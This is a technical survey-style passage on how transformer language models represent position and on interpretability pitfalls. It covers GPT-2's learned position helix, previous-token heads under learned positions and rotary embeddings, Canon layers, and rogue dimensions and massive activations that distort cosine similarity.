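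Positions in a text plausibly have the same symmetry, but no one has extended the proof to $P$, which GPT-2 learns through attention and not from co-occurrence counts. The theorem is also a reason for some caution about the PCA plots, because any set of vectors whose similarity depends smoothly on distance tends to show waves under PCA. The helix alone therefore does not establish that heads rotate it.

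### Models with learned positions and no clear periodicity

If the explanations above were sufficient, the pattern would appear in every transformer that learns absolute positions. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, tested this by computing cosine similarities between position vectors in several model families, including Meta's general-purpose OPT models, Meta's Galactica models, which were trained on academic papers, and CodeParrot, which has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code.

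| Model | Similarity between position vectors |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | smooth, strongly periodic |
| OPT 350M | periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | decreases with distance; periodicity weak or absent |
| Galactica 125M, 1.3B | periodic |
| Galactica 6.7B | closer to a plain decrease |
| CodeParrot 110M | periodic, but unlike GPT-2 small |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | different from both CodeParrot 110M and GPT-2 XL |
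| GPT-2 small, trained on neuroscience articles | weak decrease over 450 positions, then negative, then back to zero |

In all of these models, the similarity between position vectors falls with distance, at least at first. Only some of them also show strong periodicity. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because OPT 125M has the same width as GPT-2 small and lacks the pattern, while OPT 350M has it. The rows for CodeParrot and the neuroscience models suggest that training data matters, since those models use GPT-2's architecture. Luo and Love doubt that the oscillations reflect some hierarchical structure in language, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models. They leave open whether the oscillations are useful or an artefact.

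Initialisation may also help explain the helix. *Learning interpretable positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization* (2025) reports that the starting values of learned position vectors, particularly small norms, strongly affect whether the vectors develop an interpretable structure. Its experiments used a reasoning task on a grid, a simulated network and brain recordings rather than language. The results still suggest that the helix is one of several solutions that training can reach, so finding it in GPT-2 doesn't establish that OPT has it, and is even weaker evidence for Llama.

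### Position features and later layers

Sparse autoencoders also learn features for position in GPT-2. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (Chughtai and Lau, 2024) examines one trained on the sum of token and position embeddings in GPT-2 small. These inputs are unusually easy to study because each is a row of $E$ plus a row of $P$, so a researcher can compute them all. About 50 of the 24,576 features respond to position, and hardly any respond to both position and word.

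Most position features cover a range of neighbouring positions, though the first few positions each have at least one feature to themselves. Before the autoencoder's nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, a feature's response is close to a sine wave over positions, with only one crest above zero. Fifty features thus describe pieces of a single curve. Chughtai and Lau concede that listing the features loses this geometry, even if every label is accurate.

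Their autoencoder had only received texts of up to 128 tokens. On longer texts, features for early positions activated again at later positions, and word features also misfired. One that should respond to arrows responded to the fragment "leep". Autoencoders trained on Pythia, which uses RoPE, don't seem to have this problem, so the difference in position encoding affects interpretability tools in practice.

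To follow position past the input, Song and Zhong, in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), split the residual stream into averages. For text $c$ and position $t$ in a given layer,

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean at position $t$ across all texts minus $\mu$, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean across text $c$ minus $\mu$, and the last term is the remainder. In GPT-2 the position part makes up a substantial share of the vectors, needs few dimensions and traces a continuous curve in most layers. It is nearly orthogonal to the context part. In the last few layers the position part can collapse into a smaller space.

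Song and Zhong argue that this is more than the input curve carried along by the residual stream. The average norm in GPT-2 grows more than a hundredfold through the layers, and the vectors after the first layer are almost orthogonal to those before it. The input curve must then be a small part of the later sum, which suggests that the blocks write position into the stream again.

Song and Zhong report the same kind of structure in BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, although BLOOM and Llama 2 don't add position vectors to their inputs. BLOOM instead lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, and Llama 2 uses RoPE. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* also shows a position pattern in the intermediate states of a Llama model, but it fades after the first few principal components, whereas GPT-2's stays visible in every pair of the first six. Such averages show that position is present in the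 stream, but not that later layers use it.

### Position without position vectors

The causal mask alone is enough to leave traces of position. Consider an untrained model with no position encoding, whose heads attend about equally to every available token. At position $k$ a head outputs the average of $k$ value vectors. If these are orthogonal and of length 1, the output has length $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions $k$ and $m$, with $k<m$, is

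$$\sqrt{k/m}$$

Position therefore shows up in both a vector's length and its similarity to neighbouring vectors. Chi and colleagues proposed the role of length in 2023. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) proposed the role of similarity in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, and tested both in six-layer models trained on tasks such as adding numbers and reversing a string of digits. Their similarity score is the share of comparisons in which the nearer of two earlier tokens has the more similar vector, so chance is about 0.5. After one layer of attention, the score was at least 0.97 in untrained models and between 0.80 and 0.95 in trained ones. Vector length was a much less reliable guide to position after training.

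These models read at most about 22 tokens, which matters because under the formula neighbouring positions become more similar later in a sequence. Positions 5 and 6 have a similarity of 0.91, while positions 500 and 501 have a similarity of 0.999. The trace depends on the ratio of two positions rather than the distance between them, so a step of one does not look the same everywhere, as it does on a helix. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports a compatible experimental result. When the training data favoured both the beginning and the end of a sequence, models with sinusoidal vectors or RoPE learned both preferences, but a model with only the causal mask learned just the preference for the beginning.

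RoPE models also have the causal mask, and absolute position affects their attention, though almost entirely at the start of a text. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) first predicted each head's attention scores from the distance between tokens, with a free parameter for every distance, and then added the two tokens' absolute positions as predictors. Adding the positions explained an extra 1.4 to 1.8% of the variance on average in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. The increase was 25 to 31% for the first five query positions and 0.3% beyond position 200.

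Ruscio and colleagues trace it to two sources. The softmax denominator sums over more terms at later positions, and the residual stream contains something that varies with position. When they removed the causal mask from the trained models, 35% of the effect remained in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. They attribute the remaining part to the residual stream.

These shares depend heavily on the method of averaging. In Mistral, the residual stream's share is 12% overall, 51% for the first five positions and 66% as a mean over layers. Removing the mask also changes every activation in the network, as Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge. They describe their measure as a fit to the scores before the softmax, which the denominator does not directly affect. The evidence that absolute position is present in these models is much stronger than the evidence for how it divides between the two sources.

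Part of the residual-stream component comes from the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so its vector in each layer is identical in every text that opens with the same start token, and later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point. With the mask removed in Llama, replacing the start token's embedding cut the remaining effect at the first five positions by 40%. Ruscio and colleagues could not locate most of the rest. In the 1B version of Llama 3.2, removing the single direction that best predicts position reduced the effect by only 3%. GPT-2 seems very different, since a few directions hold most of its position information at the input, although one direction would not capture a helix either.

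Current models can also build their own curves for quantities that resemble position. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break. A table of token positions could not supply this count, because tokens differ in length and a line can begin anywhere. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95% of their variance. Substituting the average vector for a different count within those six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break.

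Haiku's curve has the same ringing as GPT-2's position vectors. Its attention heads compare the count with the line width by rotating one curve onto the other. But GPT-2 looks up its curve in a table, while in Haiku several attention heads in the first two layers each construct part of the curve.

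## Finding the previous token with learned positions and with rotary embeddings

Induction heads rely on previous-token heads to copy information about each token to the token after it. GPT-2 small seems to find the previous token indirectly. Its most precise previous-token head hardly uses the exact position vectors and relies on what earlier heads have written into the residual stream. The position vectors would also allow a direct method, in which a head rotates the current position one step back along the helix and attends to the position that matches. With RoPE, a single head in the first layer can find the previous token on its own.

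### A relay of heads in GPT-2 small

Adam Yedidia looked for previous-token heads in GPT-2 small by averaging each head's attention at each distance. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token receives more attention on average than the token at any other distance. This is a loose standard, and the heads that meet it differ greatly in how strongly they focus on the previous token. L3H3 (layer 3, head 3, counting from zero) gives it about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and L4H11 gives it about a hundred times as much.

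Yedidia then replaced the position vectors in each group of ten neighbouring positions with their average. L4H11's attention pattern hardly changed, although a head that matched exact positions should have spread its attention across the group. GPT-2's output also hardly changed. On a prompt that required repeating an earlier word, GPT-2 still gave the right word a probability above 99%. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

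Precise positions could also come from the causal mask, through early heads that attend evenly to all earlier tokens. To test whether L4H11 depends on earlier attention, Yedidia left the position vectors intact but stopped every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern.

To isolate the position information that earlier layers add, he gave the model a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the mean from the residual stream. The remaining vectors were almost the same whichever token he repeated. At layer 2 they also formed a helix, which lay in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace as the input helix but followed a different path.

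L2H2 reads this second helix along its tangent. On a circle of radius $r$ with angle $\omega$ between neighbouring positions, a query that points at position $t$ gives position $j$ a score of $r^2\cos(\omega(j-t))$, which is nearly the same for $t$ and its neighbours. A query along the tangent at $t$ gives $r^2\sin(\omega(j-t))$, which rises steadily through $t$. If the circle turned once over 1,024 positions, the score difference between $t$ and its neighbours would be about 330 times as large with the tangent query. Token embeddings and other components also write into these directions, and their contributions would hide a small difference.

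A rising score favours the latest tokens. The mask removes everything after the current token, which would leave the current token on top, except that L2H2 also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one. A simple model of the combination is

$$s_{t,j} = a\,(j-t) - b\,m_{t,j}$$

where $m_{t,j}$ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the current token gets 63% of the attention and the previous one 23%. Setting $b=3$ raises the previous token's share to 58%, provided no earlier token matches the current one. The head is imprecise because each step back lowers the score only by $a$. It should also fail when a word occurs twice in a row, since the previous token then matches too, and Yedidia did find that repeated tokens disturb the pattern.

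L4H11's scores before the mask, by contrast, peak at the previous token and do not dip at the current one. Yedidia describes L4H11 as an aggregator of six less precise heads: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. To test this, he averaged the position information in the residual stream, again in groups of ten, just before the head he was testing. This badly damaged L2H2 but had very little effect on L4H11. The result also explains why averaging the input vectors had so little effect, since L2H2 and the others read vectors that earlier layers have rebuilt.

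Yedidia also checked whether later layers use L4H11's output. In a prompt with a repeated list of words, GPT-2 predicted "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability. He changed L4H11's attention so that "pirate" appeared to follow "ninja", and doubled the head's output. GPT-2 then predicted "pirate" with 65% probability and "turtle" with 26%. Without the doubling, the change had little effect, perhaps because later layers also use the six earlier heads' output directly.

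Most of this evidence is attention patterns on a few prompts in one model. The interventions support the relay well, but they don't show exactly what the six heads write or how L4H11 combines it.

### How one rotary head does it

RoPE turns each pair of coordinates in a query or key by a fixed angle per token. Take one pair, with an angle of $\theta$ radians per token. Suppose that before rotation the query has length $|q|$ and angle $\alpha$ in this plane, and the key has length $|k|$ and angle $\beta$. RoPE adds $\theta t$ to the query's angle at position $t$ and $\theta j$ to the key's angle at position $j$. A dot product in a plane is the product of the lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so before scaling the score is

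$$s = |q||k|\cos\big(\theta(t-j)+\alpha-\beta\big)$$

Now suppose the weights give every token the same query and the same key, with the key one step ahead, $\beta=\alpha+\theta$. Writing $n=t-j$ for the distance, the score becomes

$$s(n)=|q||k|\cos\big(\theta(n-1)\big)$$

which peaks at $n=1$. The fastest pair in a RoPE head turns by one radian per token. The table gives the cosine for that pair, and the sum when a second pair turns at half the speed.

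| Distance $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Two pairs | 1.42 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.12 | −0.92 | −1.07 | −0.52 | −0.03 |

If these eight tokens are the whole context and the head multiplies the numbers by 10 before the softmax, a head with one pair puts 59% of its attention on the previous token and 40% on the token at distance 7, because distance 7 is almost a full turn (6.28 tokens) past distance 1. With two pairs, 99.4% goes to the previous token. The two-pair score nearly repeats at distance 14, but more pairs with other speeds can suppress that too, and a head of size 128 has 64 pairs.

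In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero and colleagues (2024) used this construction to prove that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token as sharply as desired, up to any fixed length. They also proved that a head without position encoding cannot, because if a text repeats one token, every key is the same and the attention is uniform. In Google's Gemma 7B, they found a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and relies mostly on the fastest pairs. Most other heads in the model put little weight on those pairs.

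The construction needs queries and keys that hardly depend on the token. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, checked this in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran each model on 500 texts of 6,000 tokens and selected heads that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to the token a fixed distance back. These heads show up as a diagonal line on a plot of attention, hence the "slash". All three models have such heads for distances below five.

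In these heads, either the queries or the keys were close to a single direction before rotation. In each model, one direction accounted for over 90% of the squared size of at least one of the two, averaged over the selected heads. The hidden states and weight matrices had far more varied directions. In the first layer, Cheng and colleagues trace the common direction in Qwen2.5 to large query and key biases. Gemma and Llama have no such biases, but their token embeddings share a component that the head's weights pick out. With nearly constant queries and keys, the score reduces to a sum of cosines of distance:

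$$s(n)\approx\sum_{\ell} A_\ell\cos(\theta_\ell n+\varphi_\ell)$$

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the texts with random tokens. Most of the selected heads kept more than half of their attention at the chosen distance, and many put more there than they had with the original texts. They also divided the 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow bands and left six pairs in one band unrotated. Attention at the chosen distance fell most when the six pairs were in the fast band and least when they were in the slow band.

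Their conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture is a little too strong. The random-token test shows that a trained head produces the pattern without meaningful text, but the model still has to learn the weights during training. Their proof that gradient descent produces such heads assumes a simplified two-layer model whose embeddings already share a common direction. The 10% threshold also includes many heads that attend mostly elsewhere.

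### Seven models under three position schemes

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compares models with learned positions, RoPE and ALiBi, which lowers each score in proportion to distance. Apart from biases, a GPT-2 head computes its scores from a single matrix:

$$s_{t,j}\propto \tilde{x}_t^\top M\tilde{x}_j,\qquad M=W_Q^\top W_K$$

If $M$ is symmetric, swapping the two vectors leaves the score unchanged, and all eigenvalues of $M$ are real. Imaginary parts can appear when swapping the vectors changes the score, as it does with a rotation. Li measured how much of the eigenvalues' total size comes from their imaginary parts, ranked all of a model's heads by this share, and checked where the five strongest previous-token heads fell in the ranking.

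The last column of the table reports an ablation in the RoPE models. One head at a time, Li removed the part of the head's score that distinguishes a distance of $+n$ from $-n$ and measured the loss on a task that requires induction. The figures are for the head with the largest effect.

| Model | Position | Median percentile of the five heads | Induction loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
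| GPT-2 small | learned | 21 | |
| OPT 1.3B | learned | 23 | |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned | 14 | |
| BLOOM 1.1B | ALiBi | 26 | |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE on a quarter of coordinates | 89 | 0.52 → 2.24 |
| Pythia 1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of coordinates | 85 | 0.56 → 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE | 79 | 0.30 → 0.91 |

The two groups don't overlap, but with seven models the p-value could not be lower than 0.029, and BLOOM is the only one that uses ALiBi. BLOOM's result is consistent with the idea that a head needs no rotation when position enters the model some other way. ALiBi already favours the nearest tokens, so a previous-token head would only have to suppress attention to the current token, much as L2H2 does. Li did not trace BLOOM's heads to check whether they work this way.

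In each RoPE model, the head with the largest effect was one of the two strongest previous-token heads, and between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. The worked example shows why the ablation can hurt. Since

$$\cos(n-1)=\cos 1\cos n+\sin 1\sin n$$

removing the sine term leaves $0.54\cos n$, which peaks at $n=0$. The head would attend to the current token instead of the previous one. The abstract describes induction as eliminated, which is too strong for Pythia 1.4B. If the losses are in natural-log units, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token fell there from 57% to 33%.

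These trained heads therefore depend on the rotations, but models can learn induction without them. Li also trained two-layer models without MLPs, using five seeds per condition, on sequences in which each token usually determined the next, with a new set of pairs in every sequence. Models with learned positions acquired induction after 600 steps and models with RoPE after about 940. RoPE models trained with a penalty on the sine part took about 1.4 times as long but still learned induction, and their previous-token heads used only cosines. This is possible because a sum of cosines with different signs can peak at a distance of one, and the causal mask removes the mirror-image peak at minus one.

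In the same experiment, forcing $M$ to be symmetric slowed training by a factor of 2.9 in models with learned positions, because the solution they found fastest was not symmetric. Yet GPT-2's strongest previous-token heads have fairly symmetric matrices. Li suggests that much longer training eventually produces this symmetry. Another plausible reason, for L4H11, is that it matches information from earlier heads and has little need to rotate positions. Its matrix is not purely symmetric, though, and removing the antisymmetric part raised GPT-2's induction loss by about half.

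A random matrix has an imaginary share of about 0.61, and so do the most important previous-token heads in Pythia 410M and Llama 3. During training, the typical Pythia head's share fell well below that value, while the previous-token heads' shares did not. In both Pythia models that Li followed through training, the previous-token heads' distinctive rotary pattern appeared at the same time as the behaviour, between about 1 and 4 billion tokens, so researchers could not have used it to predict which heads would become previous-token heads.

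### Learned positions late in a sequence

A head could also store the previous position as a table, with one entry for each pair of neighbours:

$$W_K=\sum_{t=2}^{T}p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top$$

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, explain why training may fill this table badly. They start from an earlier theorem by Bietti and colleagues about a two-layer model that learns pairs of the form "trigger, then output". After one gradient step on each matrix, the strength of the entry for position $t$ is roughly proportional to

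$$\frac{1}{t}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)\,\mathbb{P}(\text{first trigger at } t-1)$$

The factor $1/t$ appears because attention starts out uniform, so each of the $t$ tokens gets $1/t$ of the learning signal. The probability also shrinks as $t$ grows, since the first trigger usually comes early. With relative positions, the model has only one association to learn, "one step back", and every position contributes to learning it.

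Wang and Sato trained models with absolute and relative positions on sequences of 256 tokens. The first layer of the model with absolute positions failed to find the previous token for most positions beyond 128. The model with relative positions learned over 90% of the intended associations. However, the theory predicts that it will fail on words missing from the training data, because it learns to associate "one step back" with particular words.

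The theory doesn't imply that GPT-2 fails in the second half of its context, and Wang and Sato note that fading induction doesn't match the behaviour of real language models. They assume that position vectors are random and nearly orthogonal, but GPT-2's neighbouring vectors are nearly parallel, so what a head learns at one position carries over to the next. GPT-2 small doesn't seem to use such a table anyway. Wang and Sato's relative encoding, which adds a distance-specific vector to the keys, is also simpler than RoPE. Another of their results, that three layers can implement induction with no position encoding, is closer to Yedidia's account. The two-layer circuit needs an extra layer when the model has to work out positions first.

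### Induction heads and the query-key matrix

Previous-token heads and induction heads divide the work in the same way under both schemes. Li measured how strongly an induction head's query-key matrix overlaps with what each earlier head writes. In GPT-2, L4H11 ranked first for all three induction heads tested, ahead of at least 59 other heads. In Pythia 410M, L5H2 ranked first for all three. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) also found previous-token heads in earlier layers than induction heads in a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into one small shared vector. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. That test used 50 short passages and measured only attention. Barez and colleagues write that the mechanism behind induction becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs, though its core is still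 matching on repeated sequences.

RoPE makes the first step easier but the second harder. An induction head has to recognise an earlier occurrence whether it was 20 or 2,000 tokens ago, so it needs attention scores that change little with distance. The slow pairs come closest to providing this, and Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's queries and keys put most of their weight there, but even slow pairs drift out of alignment over a long enough text. In a 2B Gemma model trained from scratch, removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of pairs lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly, from 4.46 to 4.44 (lower is better), while removing it from the slowest three quarters raised perplexity to 4.53. GPT-2's induction heads don't have this problem, because nothing in their attention formula changes with distance.

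Interpretability researchers often study $M$ directly, since it shows what a GPT-2 head matches without running the model. With RoPE, the matrix between the two normalised vectors is

$$M_n=W_Q^\top R_{-n}W_K$$

so a head has a different matrix for every distance $n$. The familiar $W_Q^\top W_K$ is only the case $n=0$, a token attending to itself. Li produced an extreme example by forcing that matrix to be symmetric in small RoPE models. Their previous-token heads still attended one step back, and scores varied with distance just as in unconstrained models. Anyone who inspected only $W_Q^\top W_K$ would have missed the direction altogether.

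*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in terms of the freedom it removes from the queries and keys. In a head without RoPE, the queries can be transformed by any invertible matrix, and every score stays the same if the keys are transformed to cancel it. For a head of size 64, that matrix has 4,096 adjustable numbers. With RoPE, the matrix must commute with the rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale each pair of dimensions separately, which leaves 64 adjustable numbers. Adding position vectors at the input, as GPT-2 does, removes none of this freedom.

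Each pair in a RoPE head therefore means something on its own, and a researcher can examine the pairs one by one, though interpreting them isn't straightforward. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) points out that the angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the tokens as well as the weights, so content can shift the distance at which a pair's score peaks. This shift is mostly absent from Cheng and colleagues' heads because their queries or keys hardly vary. Gemma 7B also has a head that combines content and position, attending to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise.

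### Layers that mix neighbouring tokens

If the job is only to pass information to the next token, attention may be an extravagant way to do it. In Part 4.1 of his series, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, adds what he calls Canon layers, which combine each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{i=0}^{3}w_i\odot h_{t-i}$$

Each weight $w_i$ is a trained vector with one number per coordinate. The layers can go before or inside the attention block, and before or inside the MLP.

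Induction normally takes two attention layers, because a previous-token head has to act before the induction head. A Canon layer can replace the previous-token head without using attention. In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer RoPE model needed a width of at least 128. One attention layer with Canon layers solved the task at a width of 16, as did two attention layers without them.

Canon layers also make up for missing position information. On Allen-Zhu's synthetic tasks, adding them raised the accuracy of models with no position encoding from near zero to roughly that of RoPE models. The best results came from combining Canon layers with RoPE applied to only a quarter of the coordinates. He infers that the layers take over much of RoPE's role in locating nearby tokens.

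But replacing previous-token heads does not explain the whole benefit. Canon layers let RoPE models follow chains of references two to four times as long, which saving one attention layer can't account for. Putting the layers in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain. In some runs, Canon layers made a large difference to longer chains but none to single-step recall. Allen-Zhu attributes this to faster learning of multi-step tasks, and expects that ordinary models could reach similar accuracy with enough training.

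The benefit holds in larger models trained on ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2026) compares Llama-style models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. At 8 billion, Canon layers with reduced RoPE raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, from 60.6% to 62.4%. The modified model reached the ordinary one's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. These runs combine both changes, so they don't show how much each contributed. Two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), now use short convolutions of this kind on their keys, among other places.

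Neither study counted previous-token heads, so we don't know whether these heads become rarer when a model has Canon layers. The copying test shows only that a model can do without them. In Mamba, a short convolution does the previous-token head's job in induction. A researcher who finds no previous-token head in Inkling or Marin should examine the convolutions before concluding that the induction circuit is missing.

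## Rogue dimensions and the similarity measures they distort

Much of the evidence so far relies on comparing vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1, and researchers usually take a value near 1 to mean that the vectors represent similar things. But in the last layer of GPT-2 small, the vectors for two tokens picked at random from Wikipedia have an average similarity of 0.885. A handful of the 768 coordinates have values so large that they almost entirely determine the result.

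### One contribution per coordinate

A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity is one too. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this to give each coordinate $i$ its own contribution:

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The average of $c_i$ over many random pairs of tokens is the part of the expected similarity that comes from coordinate $i$.

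Take $u = (10, 1, 2)$ and compare it with three other vectors, with and without the first coordinate.

| Vector | Cosine with $u$ | Cosine without the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, −1) | 0.95 | 0 |
| (10, −1, −2) | 0.90 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0.60 | 1 |

In the top row, the first coordinate contributes 100/105, or 0.95, and the other two contributions cancel. The other rows are worse because the vector with the opposite signs to $u$ on both small coordinates scores higher than the one that matches $u$ exactly on them. A coordinate with a large mean raises every similarity, and one with a large variance can also change which pairs score as most similar.

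The large value has to be larger in a wider vector to have this effect. If two otherwise unrelated vectors share one value $M$ and each vector's remaining coordinates have length $r$, their similarity is $M^2/(M^2+r^2)$. With 767 other coordinates of typical size 1, $M = 83$ is enough for a similarity of 0.9.

### Three coordinates in GPT-2

Timkey and van Schijndel tested GPT-2 small, BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet, another text model from 2019. All four have 12 layers and a width of 768. They ran the models on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia, in sequences of 128, and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. They removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed each pair's similarity and used $r^2$ to measure how well the new values predicted the old ones. An $r^2$ of 1 would mean the removed coordinates made no difference to how pairs compare.

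| GPT-2 layer | Average similarity | Share from the top three coordinates | $r^2$ without those three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.484 | 16% | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 72% | 0.775 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 67% | 0.797 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 81% | 0.352 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 97% | 0.232 |

In the middle layers, the three coordinates supply most of the average, but the differences between pairs largely survive without them. In the last two layers most of those differences disappear as well. One coordinate supplies 76% of the average in layer 12, yet removing it alone leaves an $r^2$ of 0.819, so it must be fairly steady from token to token. (The figures for removing five coordinates match those for three to the last digit in every transformer layer, which looks like a copying error.)

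The other three models have the same problem. In XLNet's eleventh layer, a single coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the expected similarity. By comparison, no coordinate accounts for more than about 11% in Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

### Effect on predictions, and a repair

Timkey and van Schijndel also checked whether the same coordinates dominate the models' predictions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed across 10,000 predictions. In GPT-2's last layer, zeroing any of the three dominant coordinates made almost no difference to the probabilities.

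That result is a little less general than it sounds. The test zeroed a coordinate by setting its LayerNorm gain and bias to zero, but LayerNorm applies these after dividing the whole vector by a standard deviation that includes the coordinate. So the test removes what the coordinate adds to the logits, but not its effect on the scale of the other 767 coordinates.

Newer models can depend on such coordinates much more. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They selected coordinates whose median value over 50,000 texts was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer, finding 4 to 38 per model. Zeroing them lowered next-token accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen2.5 14B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates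 never lowered accuracy by more than 0.1%. But Gemma 2 9B and OPT 13B lost less than half a percentage point when the selected coordinates were zeroed, so a model's age alone doesn't explain the difference. Macocco and colleagues also removed all the selected coordinates together, while the GPT-2 test removed them one at a time.

For measuring similarity, the repair is simple. Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's mean over a sample of text and divides by its standard deviation:

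$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After standardisation, similarities between words agreed better with human ratings in almost every layer of all four models that Timkey and van Schijndel tested. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in GPT-2's last layer, where the rogue coordinates also vary a great deal. Comparing the rank order of coordinates helped everywhere, though often less than standardisation. Once standardised, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones, so the earlier impression that these models lose word meaning near the output came largely from the similarity measure.

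### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Rogue dimensions stand out across ordinary tokens, unlike massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens and can be about 1,000 times the mean. Macocco and colleagues report that massive activations typically involve four or fewer coordinates in a whole model and are most prominent in the middle layers. The researchers found none in the last layers of the eight models they studied.

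A rogue dimension can also hold massive activations. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-235B, where the first token has massive activations in coordinates 1806 and 1423. Coordinate 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens. They call such a coordinate a residual sink, by analogy with attention sinks. Some other models have only residual sinks. In Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, no value in the residual stream exceeds 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is still consistently larger than the rest across tokens. In gpt-oss, a learned sink term removes massive activations from real tokens, but residual sinks remain.

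In GPT-2 small, the coordinates with massive activations overlap at least partly with the rogue dimensions. The first position has massive activations in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. Coordinate 138 is also unusual for ordinary tokens, with a mean far from zero and high variance across the token embeddings. It is less certain that all three match Timkey and van Schijndel's three, since their text gives the number of XLNet's top coordinate but not of GPT-2's.

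When they removed the three coordinates with the highest variance, $r^2$ for Euclidean distance fell below 0.04 in layers 7 to 10 but stayed at 0.974 in layer 11. Massive activations at the first token would produce such a drop, because about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token and the distances in those pairs would be far larger than all the others. So the three most variable coordinates in the middle layers are probably the ones with massive activations. The coordinates that distort cosine similarity in the last two layers may be different.

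### Why particular coordinates

Most of GPT-2's equations have no preferred coordinates. If someone rotated the residual stream and adjusted every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the output would stay the same. LayerNorm breaks this symmetry, mainly because it has a separate gain for each coordinate. The training algorithm can break it too. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps running averages of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$, for each weight separately, and changes the weight by

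$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Because it rescales each weight on its own, the result depends on the choice of coordinates. With plain gradient descent, rotating the coordinates would simply rotate the update.

Two teams tested these explanations in 2024. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues first trained models with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and with a normalisation without gains. All the models developed outlier coordinates, so gains cannot be the only cause. The team measured outliers by a form of kurtosis that equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large and 768 when a single one dominates. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, this kurtosis was 61.4 with Adam. Raising $\epsilon$, which makes Adam adapt its step size less to each parameter, lowered it to 43.6. Switching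 to SOAP, an optimiser that applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients, lowered it to 5.1.

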